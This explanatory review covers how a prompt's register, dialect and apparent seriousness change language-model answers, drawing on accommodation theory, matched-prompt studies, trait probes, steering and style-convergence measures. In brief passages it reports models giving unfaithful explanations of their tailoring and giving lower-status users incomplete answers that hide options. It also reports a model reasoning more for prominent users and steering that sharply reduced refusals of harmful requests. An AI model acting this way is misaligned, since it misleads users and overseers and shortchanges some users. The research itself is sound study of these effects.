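# How a prompt's style and seriousness change the quality of a language model's answer

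## Register, accommodation and what makes an answer worse

Two people can ask a language model the same question with different spelling, vocabulary, politeness and tone, and the answers they get may differ in accuracy, depth and thoroughness as well as in tone. Linguists and psychologists have studied for decades how speakers change what they say to suit their listeners, and researchers who study language models now use some of the same vocabulary.

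### One case in two voices

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a language model retell 1,000 cases from a set of US medical licensing questions in several voices, and used an automated audit to check that the original facts survived. One case concerns a patient with frontotemporal dementia. The version in a clinician's voice contains the words "no hallucinations". A version that frames the illness through family and tradition has the patient state the same fact as "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Given the clinician's version, 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia, but given the patient's, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, whose defining feature is visual hallucinations.

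Those models had to pick from a list. If a doctor and the patient had each typed the case into a chatbot and asked what the illness probably was, many differences between the replies would be helpful. The doctor doesn't need "frontotemporal" explained. The patient might get a sentence on what the word means, fewer abbreviations, and a question to ask at the next appointment. But a reply that names Lewy body dementia instead of Pick's disease is worse, however kindly it is worded. The patient's reply is also worse if it names the right disease but omits other possible diagnoses that the doctor was told about and the patient needed to know.

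The doctor and the patient are writing in different *registers*. A register is the variety of language a person uses in a situation, such as formal, casual or technical. Singh and colleagues use the term in roughly this sense, following the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad. A dialect, by contrast, is associated with where speakers come from and which group they belong to. A cardiologist who writes a referral letter and then texts a friend changes register but keeps her dialect. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, separate the two by testing prompts in six varieties of English, including African American English and Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), and also in formal and informal Standard English.

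A *seriousness cue* is anything in a prompt that suggests how much the answer matters, such as a deadline, a stated risk, a joke or an "lol just curious". Casual register and low-stakes cues are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but someone whose father has just collapsed may also write in lower case with no punctuation.

### What counts as worse

An answer's quality has several parts, which can vary independently. Accuracy is whether its claims are true. Completeness is whether it covers what the question called for. Depth is how much it explains. A reply that tells the patient why the absence of hallucinations counts against Lewy body dementia has more depth than one that only names Pick's disease. Specificity is whether the content is definite enough to use. For example, "see a specialist" is true but doesn't much help someone who doesn't know which kind to see.

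Effort belongs with these, although it describes the work that goes into an answer rather than the finished text. It means observable work, such as how much reasoning a model writes out before it replies or whether it checks a calculation, and implies nothing about inner experience. A model can put in a lot of effort and still give a wrong answer.

The score excludes tone, which is difficult because graders often mix presentation with substance. The automated judge in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gives separate marks for relevancy, completeness, structural clarity and scope. Structural clarity depends partly on layout, so a single total would let a tidy layout make up for missing content.

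Completeness is the difficult component because it depends on the reader. An explanation that a patient needs may be unnecessary for a doctor. Knowing how people adjust to each other helps us judge when a shorter or simpler answer is worse.

### Accommodation

The social psychologist Howard Giles founded communication accommodation theory about fifty years ago. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, describe it as an attempt to explain when, how and why people adjust to one another in conversation, and how recipients judge the adjustment.

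The best-known form of accommodation is *convergence*, in which a speaker's style becomes more like the other person's. *Communication, context, and consequence* (Giles, Coupland and Coupland, 1991) collects studies of convergence in speech rate, pauses, accent, sentence length and even smiling. During the Watergate hearings, John Dean, the former White House counsel, changed the formality of his vocabulary to match successive Senate questioners. Convergence varies in degree. Someone who speaks at 50 words a minute, talking to a partner who speaks at 100, may speed up to 75, to 100, or beyond it.

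In *divergence*, speakers make their style less like the other person's. In one experiment, a very English-sounding interviewer asked people who were learning Welsh why they bothered with a "dying language with a dismal future". The learners broadened their Welsh accents in reply, and some used Welsh words. People can also keep their own style, which the theory calls *maintenance*.

Giles and colleagues explain convergence mainly by a wish for approval or belonging, but also allow for more practical motives, such as making a sale. They expect people to converge more towards those with power. In a bilingual factory in Quebec, for example, foremen converged more to managers than to workers.

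In experiments that Giles and colleagues review, speakers shifted their speech rate and accent towards how they believed their partner spoke, regardless of how the partner actually spoke. As a result, speakers of high and low status who had started out sounding alike came to sound different. The low-status speaker sped up and took on a more standard accent to match a stereotype of high status, while the high-status speaker did the reverse.

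Elderspeak, the simplified speech that carers often use with older people, shows the effect of guessing wrongly what a listener needs. It is slow and high-pitched, with few long words, and uses endearments and "we" to mean "you". *The two faces of elderspeak* quotes a carer helping somebody dress: "Okay sweetheart, we're going to put our sweater on now, aren't we?" *Understanding Elderspeak* (Shaw, Gordon and Williams, 2020) reviewed 83 articles and attributed the habit mainly to ageism, triggered by signs of age or impairment. The studies had mixed results on whether it helps older people understand. *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients* reports that it is often well meant but is associated with lower self-esteem and a feeling of being patronised.

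Giles and colleagues describe nurses who used baby talk with residents of institutions regardless of what the residents could do. The more independent residents found it demeaning, while others with far lower abilities found it nurturing. Talk to foreigners can go wrong in a similar way, as when native English speakers lower their speech to match how they wrongly imagine Singaporeans sound.

In accommodation theory, *over-accommodation* means adjusting more than the other person wants, and *under-accommodation* means adjusting less. *Over-convergence* means adjusting more than people do in comparable conversations. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) compares a model's replies with the human replies in the same dialogues, so it measures over-convergence. A model could over-converge without over-accommodating if it copied a user's style more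 than any person would and the user didn't mind.

Most of this concerns how things are said. A nurse who calls a resident "dear" may still give them the right pill and explain it fully. The important question for answer quality is whether the nurse also leaves out the side effects. Formal language can also convey less. Giles and colleagues cite an observation that doctors' professional talk mixes jargon with abstract, vague statements, which can leave patients less sure of their own condition.

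### Audience design

The term *audience design* refers to two different ideas. One comes from the sociolinguist Allan Bell, who argued in *Language style as audience design* (1984) that style is essentially a response to an audience. The standard view at the time, from William Labov, was that people speak more formally the more attention they pay to their own speech.

Bell re-examined Labov's main evidence, an experiment that played noise through headphones to stop people from hearing themselves, and also turned them away from the interviewer. For one consonant, the noise changed a speaker's pronunciation more than turning away did (13 percentage points against 4). For another, the noise had no consistent effect on the same speaker, while turning away cut standard pronunciation by 24 points without noise and 9 with it. These results cover only one speaker and two consonants, so they can't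 settle much. Bell has better evidence from New Zealand newscasters who read for different stations from the same studios on the same day. Their style changed consistently with the station, and it is hard to believe that their attention did too.

Bell ranks listeners by how much they matter to the speaker. The addressee matters most, followed by auditors, who are part of the conversation but aren't being addressed, and then overhearers, who are merely within earshot. Eavesdroppers have no effect, because the speaker doesn't know they are there.

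Bell also used recordings of a travel agency assistant to calculate how far she shifted her pronunciation for different clients. With clients from the three occupational classes below her own, she moved on average about 55% of the way from her usual pronunciation to theirs. With clients from higher classes, her shifts were small, and half of them were away from the clients' pronunciation. The Quebec foremen, by contrast, shifted towards the speech of people of higher rank. Bell's explanation is that the assistant had business to win, which suggests that social rank alone is a poor predictor of who adjusts to whom.

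The psychologist Herbert Clark uses the term "audience design" in a different sense. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, argue that speakers build each utterance for particular listeners out of *common ground*, the knowledge and beliefs they take themselves to share, and that listeners rely on this to work out what the speaker meant. Common ground comes mainly from membership of the same community, shared experiences and earlier conversation. Clark (2025) points out in *Common Ground* that doctors can take words like "myocardial" and "infarction" for granted among themselves. He adds that chatbots have no biography and belong to no profession, which limits the common ground people can establish with them.

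Bell's audience design concerns how speakers phrase things for their audience, while Clark's concerns what they need to say in the first place. On Clark's account, a short answer need not be a worse one, because it can leave out what the reader already knows. A cardiologist who asks about a drug interaction doesn't need to be told what an interaction is, but the same omission makes the answer worse for a reader who needs that explanation and doesn't have it.

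Clark and Murphy also describe an experiment that suggests style is hard to separate from content. A researcher showed Stanford students a photograph of President Ronald Reagan beside his much less famous budget director, David Stockman. When he asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", they named Reagan. When he asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", only two of 20 took him to mean Reagan. Both questions contained the words "this man", but the students inferred from the rest of the wording what he expected them to know, and so whom he meant.

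### Comparing two wordings

The natural experiment on a language model is a *matched-prompt comparison*, which keeps a question's content fixed and varies only its style or the apparent user. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, give it a formal basis. Their toy example is "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American user and a brown ball, whereas "colour" suggests a British user and a black and white one. Call the background that the model infers B and its answer Y. The model is personalising its answers if, for some pair of backgrounds b₀ and b₁,

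P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁)),

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the background and does not merely observe it. Jin and colleagues had no way to set B inside a model. They therefore rewrite the question in the style of another background, keep its meaning the same, and compare the paired answers.

Their definition picks up any difference at all, brown footballs included. They regard that kind of cultural adaptation as good for the user, and answers that vary with a student's socioeconomic background as harmful. A measure of harm to quality has to be narrower. If Q is an answer's score and s is the content of the question, the effect of style is

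Δ = E[Q | s, style 1] − E[Q | s, style 2].

E is the expected value, in practice an average over many questions and over repeated answers to each prompt, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. When a model tailors its answers well, two replies can differ in every sentence while Δ stays at zero. But Δ can also be zero because losses on some questions cancel gains on others, so it helps to check the individual pairs too.

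A difference in answers can be attributed to style only if the content of the prompt stayed fixed. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) phrases each of 600 clinical questions in five styles and attributes any difference in the output to the wording. But one of the styles tells the model to respond as a practising physician, which adds an instruction rather than only changing the register. For *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), a model rewrote technical terms at about a fifth-grade reading level, and a test confirmed that the median jargon score fell from 4.52 to 3.83. This shows that the style changed, but not that the rest of the content stayed the same.

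The retellings by Singh and colleagues are even less tightly controlled. All 12 models they tested were less accurate on the versions in patients' voices, but those versions averaged 261 and 301 words, against 117 for the clinician's. About half of them left out the patient's age as a number, and most added some clinically relevant detail. The model that wrote them also ran at a more random setting. The accuracy gap remained after checks on length, age and added detail, but Singh and colleagues still decline to attribute it to register alone. The looser design does have an advantage, because real patients add details, and a pair of prompts that differ only in polish may not resemble anything people would type.

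*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examines whether users shift toward a model's style as well as the model toward theirs. If they do, a user's style late in a long conversation is partly a result of the model's, a complication that single prompts avoid.

### Training and motive

Developers build a chat model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any document, usually in the same style.

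*Instruction tuning* then trains the model on example requests with suitable replies, so it answers a question where a pretrained model might continue with more questions.

In *preference training*, people or automated graders judge which of several answers is best, and the model is trained to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. One common method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies. Some developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

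Accommodation theory provides categories for classifying what models do and hypotheses worth testing, but a model can converge on its user's style without a human motive such as the wish to belong or be liked. Blevins and colleagues, who use these categories, suspect that the mechanisms in people and in models are very different. Preference training does resemble an approval motive from the outside, because it rewards whatever graders like. Giles and Gardikiotis report a study in which people rated robots that over-accommodated higher than robots that under-accommodated. If chatbot graders share that view, preference training could push models to accommodate too much, even if the models have no wish for approval.

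## How models guess who is asking

Unless a developer or user supplies a profile, a chat model can learn about the person typing only from the conversation. Pretraining rewards inferring who the writer is, because this helps a model predict the rest of the text. For example, a child and a physicist will use different words to write about gravity.

Language models could already infer some of a writer's traits from text in 2024. Researchers gave GPT-3.5, a now-outdated OpenAI model, about 300 words of each person's dating-site essays and asked it to choose the author's traits from a list. It got gender right 86% of the time (baseline about 50%), ethnicity 82% (baseline 60%) and college education 79% (baseline 56%). It did much worse than the baseline on sexual orientation. Dating profiles describe their authors, unlike a request for a recipe, and accuracy on gender fell to 80% on school essays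 with set topics.

A model that can infer a user's education when asked may still not use that information when the user wants a recipe. Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that a trait can be decoded from the model's internal activity, that the model uses it when answering, and that using it makes the answer worse. Asking the model whether it uses a trait is little help. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) cites earlier work in which models did not report tailoring their answers and gave unfaithful explanations of their reasoning.

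### Training a probe

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear *probe* is a simple classifier that estimates some property from that list. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues trained probes to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta.

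They first needed conversations labelled with the user's traits. Finding no suitable real ones, they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations in which an imagined user had an assigned trait. To the end of each they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations x at its last token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

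p = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the probe's weights θ, until p is high for, say, older users and low for everyone else. Each category has its own probe, and the researchers repeat the training at every layer to find where the probe works best. To read a new conversation, they add the same sentence, run the result through the model and compute p.

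On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

These figures are less impressive than they look because the imagined users were created to display the trait. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier that only counts short runs of text in the same conversations, without using the model. It scored between 92% and 98%, about as well as the probes. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out that the model represents its user. Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy rises in deeper layers, and take this as a sign that the probes don't rely on the raw text alone. But deeper layers might only make the same verbal clues easier for a linear classifier to combine.

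In a harder test with real users, Chen and colleagues had 19 volunteers chat with the model while the probes ran. After six turns, the readings matched what the volunteers reported about their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over whole conversations, the readings were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%). The group was small, and almost all the volunteers were students or researchers.

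Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used far more data, including 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. Their probes on two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, mostly beat simple baselines, but not by enough to be reliable. The best scored around 70 out of 100 when choosing between two equally common groups, and around 40 when choosing among all the groups in the data. They also asked Kimi K2.6, a frontier model from 2026, to state each user's traits. It did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. On education it scored 33, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 60. They had switched off its extended reasoning to save money, so it may do better with reasoning on.

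Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, partly explain the gap. They asked three small open models multiple-choice questions about the user after each conversation, and treated each model's answers as its beliefs, whether or not they were true. Probes trained on prompts with an explicit or stereotyped cue about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts. On natural conversations, they scored only 0.39 to 0.43, while probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72. Models apparently represent a trait differently when the user states it than when they have to infer it, so a probe's near-perfect score on artificial users is weak evidence that it will work on ordinary chats.

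### Which words move the reading

An August 2026 experiment tested individual cues by changing one feature at a time in 48 neutral messages about subjects such as travel, cooking and money. This produced 520 pairs, and the experiment measured how much each change shifted the outputs of a set of probes on Llama-3.2-3B.

The gender probe assigned a neutral message a 0.94 probability of having a male author. Adding "as a dad of three" raised this to 0.996, while "as a mum of three" lowered it only to 0.50. The two phrases are equally strong evidence, but the probe favours male by default. Its score for a neutral message, before σ converts it into a probability, is about 2.75. "Dad" adds 2.75 to that score, while "mum" subtracts 2.75, which cancels the default and leaves a score of zero, equivalent to a probability of 0.50.

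The probe rated "My husband and I" as slightly more male than the neutral message, at 0.97. This is a single phrase and a small difference, but it suggests that the probe may respond partly to male words, regardless of whom they describe.

Other models default to male too. Holmov and colleagues found that their three models represent the average user as male, European and middle-income, although with low confidence. They think this default reflects the chats they used. Kimi K2.6 also guessed "male" too often.

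Adding one emoji changed the guess about the user's gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. More complex grammar raised the guessed level of education. Writing in lower case or without punctuation lowered the guessed education category in 7% of pairs, and typos did so in 8%. Words such as "five-star" changed the guess about socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, but words such as "cheapest" did so in only 1 of 16. Expanding contractions had almost no effect on the guess about any trait, nor did switching between American and British spelling. The cues had much the same relative effects on three larger open models.

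Casual typing can lower a probe's estimate of a user's education, but a single edit usually doesn't change the category. Garg's objection applies here too, since these probes use the same method as those of Chen and colleagues. A typo could change the probe's output without making the model treat the user as less educated.

### From the wording to the answer

Jin and colleagues, whose football example appeared earlier, explain how a question's wording could affect the answer. The question's meaning always shapes the answer, and if the model personalises, so does the background it infers from the wording. They put 1,650 questions to seven models in American and British wording, and all seven gave significantly different answers to the two versions.

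Their account assumes that style affects the answer only through this inferred background. But a model trained to continue text in the style it finds might answer careless wording carelessly without guessing anything about the user. Comparing two wordings can't separate these explanations. *Steering* comes closer to separating them, because it changes the model's activations directly and leaves the wording unchanged.

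Chen and colleagues steered by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations:

x′ = x + N·v,

where v is the direction that the probe associates with, say, high socioeconomic status, and N is the strength of the push. They trained a second set of probes for this purpose, on the end of the user's last message without the added sentence about the user's traits. These read the traits slightly less accurately but steered better. The researchers applied the push in ten of the model's layers as it wrote each token of its answer.

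For each trait, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style your hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, steered in opposite directions, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its intended user. GPT-4 matched them correctly for all the questions on age and education, 97% of those on socioeconomic status and 93% of those on gender. Random guessing would have been correct half the time.

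This is good evidence that the model can use these directions, but weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary conversations, because Chen and colleagues chose a push strong enough to have an effect, and a real user's wording may move the activations much less. With Holmov and colleagues' method, pushing Llama-3.1-8B towards a new belief about one trait changed 78% of its answers about that trait, but also 37% of its answers about the other twelve, so steering income may also steer education. In the same model, shifting the inferred intent from hostile to benign cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%.

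The August 2026 experiment included one test of the whole path from emoji to inferred gender to answer. A user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding one emoji flipped the gender reading from male to female, and the answer shifted towards anxiety and reassurance. When steering pushed the reading back to male with the emoji still in place, the shift disappeared. This result is consistent with the emoji acting through inferred gender, but it is a single example.

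### When tailoring makes the answer worse

A tailored answer can be better, worse or simply different. One man in the study by Chen and colleagues kept getting suggestions for dresses and would have been happy with an answer based on stereotypes about men.

Other changes are harder to defend. When asked about getting to Hawaii, LLaMa2Chat suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights. A note that connecting flights are often cheaper would have suited a tight budget, but this answer hid an option from the user. The man who had been offered dresses also asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set the status to low and got eight days. Three participants found that answers became more detailed when they set the gender to male. These are losses of accuracy, completeness and depth,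 but people found them by forcing the controls to one side, so we can't tell from them how often a user's own wording has the same effect.

To look for a loss of quality without steering, Jin and colleagues had seven models write essays from 518 prompts, each written in three styles: Standard American English, African American English and the English of a second-language learner. They scored the essays automatically. By their stated threshold, six of the seven models show a significant difference in quality between at least two of the styles, though they report a difference only for Alpaca, an early and weak model. Alpaca's gaps are by far the largest. The direction of the gaps varies from model to model, so the results don't show a consistent penalty for African American English or learner English.

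Neplenbroek and colleagues placed questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics after real conversations, and compared the advice three open models gave different groups. Where groups differed significantly in the salary they were told to ask for, the largest gap between groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On the yes-or-no questions, groups differed on at most two answers in 50. The recommended salary could differ much more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000.

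The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's traits did. The model told people who had been discussing luxury travel to ask for more, and people who had been discussing budgets or job hunting to ask for less. Younger people talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower figures. A group can therefore get different advice even if the model never infers who its members are, so a fair comparison has to hold the topic constant.

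During training, early versions of Anthropic's frontier model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, examined one such reply, in Russian, with a tool that translates activations into text. The translations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. Because the tool's translations can include false details, the researchers looked for independent evidence and found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. A reply is worse when it is in a language the user may not read, and the guess behind this one appears to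 have come from a training mistake that developers could look for and fix.

A user's identity can also affect effort. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the names, email addresses and jobs of different people. When the model predicted how it would act in ethical dilemmas, it reasoned before answering 4 percentage points more often for well-known AI figures than for ordinary users. For Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, the increase was 25 points. Across the main experiments, the model's visible reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials. Because the researchers supplied the identities, the results don't show whether a formal or casual style has a similar effect.

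### Guessing expertise on purpose

In all these cases the guess is a by-product, but Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, built a system specifically to guess the user's expertise and adjust its answers to match. For each question, a language model receives the text and a summary of how the person typed it: how long they held each key, the gaps between keys, their speed and use of backspace. The model then places the person on a five-point scale from novice to expert, and the system uses a second prompt to get an answer at that level.

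Forty people, mostly university students, asked 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise on each. ExPerT's guesses of these ratings were off by 0.398 of a level on average, compared with 1.162 for the best earlier method. But the earlier method is a weak baseline, because guessing "novice" every time would do better. About half of the questions came from self-rated novices, and the published counts imply that this constant guess would give an error of about 0.95.

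Typing data contributed less than the headline result suggests, because the system's error was 0.488 with the text alone. With or without typing data, the system had ten earlier questions from the same person, labelled with that person's own ratings. It did worse when the examples came from other people instead. In one case, its stated reason for choosing "beginner" began with the user's earlier ratings.

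Keystroke data did help with some questions whose wording was misleading. A self-rated expert in computer science typed "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling". From the text alone, the model classified this as a novice's request for an overview. The full system classified the user as an expert because they typed the technical terms fluently. Experts often ask short, plain questions, so a model that judges by wording alone can easily give them answers that are too basic.

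Adjusting answers to the level of expertise people reported raised their average satisfaction from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5. In a follow-up with 16 of the participants, satisfaction was 3.59 without any adjustment, 3.98 with the inferred level and 4.01 with the reported one. Inferring expertise therefore worked nearly as well as asking, at least for people whose earlier ratings the system already had. Satisfaction doesn't measure accuracy, though, and a reader may be pleased with a simpler answer without knowing what it left out.

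## How closely answers copy the user's style

The effect of a user's writing style is easiest to look for in the style of the model's reply. Several research groups have measured how closely models copy their users' style, and their results disagree. Some report that models copy users more than people copy each other, and others that models' style stays further from the user's than a person's would. Much of the disagreement comes from how the groups measure copying.

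### Two measures

*Style matching* compares how much of something two texts contain. If a is the amount in the user's message and b the amount in the reply, the score is

1 − |a − b| / (a + b).

A 20-word message and a 60-word reply score 1 − 40/80 = 0.5 for length, and two texts of equal length score 1. Researchers more often apply the formula to *function words*, which are grammatical words such as articles, pronouns and prepositions, because people choose these words with little thought and their use depends less on the topic. They calculate each class of function word as a share of each text, score each class with the formula, and average the scores.

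The score depends on the ratio between the two amounts. If prepositions make up 12% of one text and 14% of the other, the score is 0.92. If negations such as "not" make up 1% and 3%, it is only 0.5, although the gap is two percentage points in both cases. Swapping the two texts doesn't change the score, so it doesn't show which writer adapted to the other. A high score doesn't even show that either of them adapted, because two strangers may happen to write alike.

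*Directional convergence* separates the two speakers. It is the chance that a reply has some feature when the user's message has it, minus the overall chance that a reply has it:

P(reply has it | message has it) − P(reply has it).

Suppose a model answers 100 messages, 40 of which contain a negation. It uses a negation in 50 of its replies, including 30 of the replies to those 40 messages. Its score is 30/40 − 50/100 = 0.25. A score of zero would mean that the user's negations made no difference, and a negative score would mean that the model used negations less often than usual when the user had just used one.

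### Taking over a human conversation

Blevins and colleagues gave 16 open models the first five turns of conversations between two people and had each model write one speaker's part from the sixth turn on. The conversations came from everyday dialogues on English-learning websites, film scripts and radio interviews. The original speaker's replies were the control.

In 79% of the 48 combinations of model and collection, the model reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the person had. It matched the length of the previous turn more closely than the person did in 62.5% of combinations, and repeated more names in 35%. For function words, the share ranged from 10% to 56%, depending on the class of function word.

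The length figure is doubtful. For all 16 models, the published length scores on the radio interviews are identical to those on the film scripts, to five decimal places, which looks like a mistake in the tables. Film characters are also an easy standard to exceed, because their replies matched the previous line better than a randomly chosen line did on only one of the nine classes of function words.

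Instruction-tuned models copied less than pretrained ones on most features. Blevins and colleagues suggest that pretrained models keep to one style because many of their training documents have a single author, while instruction tuning encourages models to add something new. In one dialogue, a shop assistant points out where the medicine is. The largest pretrained Gemma model replied "Thank you." The tuned version replied "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" The "And" counts as a mismatch in style because the shop assistant's line contained no conjunction.

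Some of the pretrained models' apparent copying comes from how matches are counted: two texts that both lack a word class count as a match. The models used few quantifiers, such as "some" or "many", whatever the other speaker had said, and most turns in the dialogues have none either.

Names were the exception. In the everyday dialogues, name overlap with the previous turn averaged 1.5% for people, about 1.4% to 2.2% for pretrained models, and 3.7% to 6.7% for tuned models.

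Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, counted shared grammar instead of shared words in the models' replies to the everyday dialogues. A parser breaks each sentence into rules, such as "a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun", and the analysis checks which rules from one turn reappear in the next. By this measure, instruction tuning increases copying, since tuned models reused 19% to 26% of the rules and pretrained models reused 14% to 17%. Every tuned model also reused more than the person had.

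But the tuned models' replies contained more grammar rules overall, and they also shared more rules with messages from unrelated conversations. When Eberstadt compared replies with the same number of rules, the odds of reusing a given rule were about 40% lower for a tuned model than for a pretrained one. In that comparison, three of the eight tuned models showed no detectable difference from people, while every pretrained model reused rules more than people did. Whether tuning appears to increase or reduce copying therefore depends on whether the comparison controls for the number of rules in each reply.

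### Real conversations with ChatGPT

Taking over somebody's half of a film script is not what chatbots usually do. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Terra Blevins turned to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who agreed to share them. She sampled up to 5,000 in each of eight languages and measured directional convergence both ways. For comparison she used two collections of English conversations between people. These are the English scores:

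| Who is converging | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, towards its users | .068 | .442 |
| Users, towards ChatGPT | .035 | .141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | .036 | .132 |
| People in technical support chats | .020 to .022 | .103 to .104 |

ChatGPT converged about twice as much as its users on function words and three times as much on nouns. Users converged toward ChatGPT much as people converge toward each other, except that they converged more on negations. The gap between model and user appeared in all eight languages. ChatGPT's score was two to three times its users' score when averaged over function words, and three to four times as high on nouns. Neither side consistently converged more as a conversation went on.

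These conversations were with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and all came from one company's chatbot.

The noun figure probably reflects staying on topic as much as copying style. Blevins counted only common nouns, and in English only those with at least one synonym, so that using one would be a choice. But the list still includes "code", "story" and "game", and a reply to a request for help with code will almost certainly contain the word "code".

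Directional convergence also tends to give a higher score to whoever uses the feature more often. Suppose 40% of users' messages and 80% of the model's replies contain a negation, and 38% of neighbouring pairs contain one on both sides, whichever speaker goes first. If the two were unrelated, the last figure would be 32%, so the link is real and equally strong in both directions. Yet the model's score is 38/40 − 0.80 = 0.15, while the user's is 38/80 − 0.40 = 0.075.

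Some of the twofold gap on function words could come from the length of ChatGPT's replies, since longer texts contain more words of every class. The English ChatGPT conversations averaged about 2,560 tokens, compared with 130 for the everyday dialogues and 240 for the support chats, and most of the extra text is presumably ChatGPT's. How much of the gap comes from length depends on how often each side used each class of word, which the published scores don't show.

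### Studies that find less copying

Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. They applied the style-matching formula to function words in 29,037 English conversations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both averaged about 0.68, whereas human conversations usually score between 0.83 and 0.94. Most other chatbots they examined scored lower than the two GPT models. When they explained the score to Llama 3 8B and asked it to maximize its score, its average rose only from 0.64 to 0.67.

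*LLMs Stick to the Point, Humans to Style*, a companion paper by the same three researchers, found that models' answers matched the questions more closely in meaning than human answers did, but less closely in style.

*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a conference paper from August 2026, reports a similar pattern in 148,484 conversations between people and AI in mainland China and Hong Kong. Convergence in meaning was about 77%, but divergence in language was about 57%, with the AI adapting more than the people. The abstract doesn't name the models or the measures, so these percentages can't be compared with the other scores. The pattern is consistent with Blevins's results for Chinese, where ChatGPT's convergence was .590 on nouns, the highest of the eight languages, but only .050 on function words.

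### Why the results differ

Style matching measures how close the reply is to the message, while directional convergence measures whether the reply changes when the message does. A model can shift towards each of its users and still end up far from all of them. For example, if articles make up 2% of one user's words and 6% of another's, and the model's replies to them contain 8% and 9%, the model has adjusted, because it used more articles with the user who uses more. But its matching scores are 0.4 and 0.8, and their average of 0.6 is well below the usual human range.

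This is probably the main reason Blevins and Durandard and colleagues disagree about ChatGPT. The chatbot had a strong style of its own, and small shifts away from it didn't make its answers resemble a user's short commands. The low matching score therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT ignored how its users wrote.

The studies also use different human comparisons. Blevins and colleagues used the original speakers' replies in their first study, which is the best control. Durandard and colleagues used a general range for human conversations. But a user who types "fix this function" and a model that explains the fix have different roles, unlike two friends chatting. Two people would probably also score low if one gave orders and the other wrote explanations.

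Even the ranking of word classes depends on the length of the texts. In the short everyday dialogues, negations had the highest matching scores, and two randomly paired turns scored 0.81 on them. Prepositions had the lowest scores for random pairs. Durandard and colleagues, who dropped messages of fewer than 20 words and pooled each speaker's text, found the reverse, with prepositions highest and negations usually lowest. Most short turns contain no negations, so two turns often match because neither has any. Longer texts contain a few, and small differences between small numbers lower the score.

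In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) compared each message in 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o to the partner's previous message. They used a different baseline, a message from a randomly chosen other conversation. The model adapted strongly in its first replies and then levelled off. Users slowly became more like the model, but only in their use of pronouns. Blevins found no gradual change in users. However, her measure covers one exchange at a time, and she points out that people who adjust by a steady amount at every turn can still grow more alike over a whole conversation.

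### When the request is casual

Of these studies, only the one by Kou and colleagues compares matched prompts. They put 287 requests into plain, informal and formal English, among other varieties, and compared the replies. Their convergence ratio is the difference in style between two replies divided by the difference in style between the two requests. If the casual request is 40 points more informal than the plain version and the reply to it is 2 points more informal, the ratio is 2/40 = 0.05. They left out quotations and any run of four words that also appeared in the request, so repeating the user's phrases did not raise the ratio.

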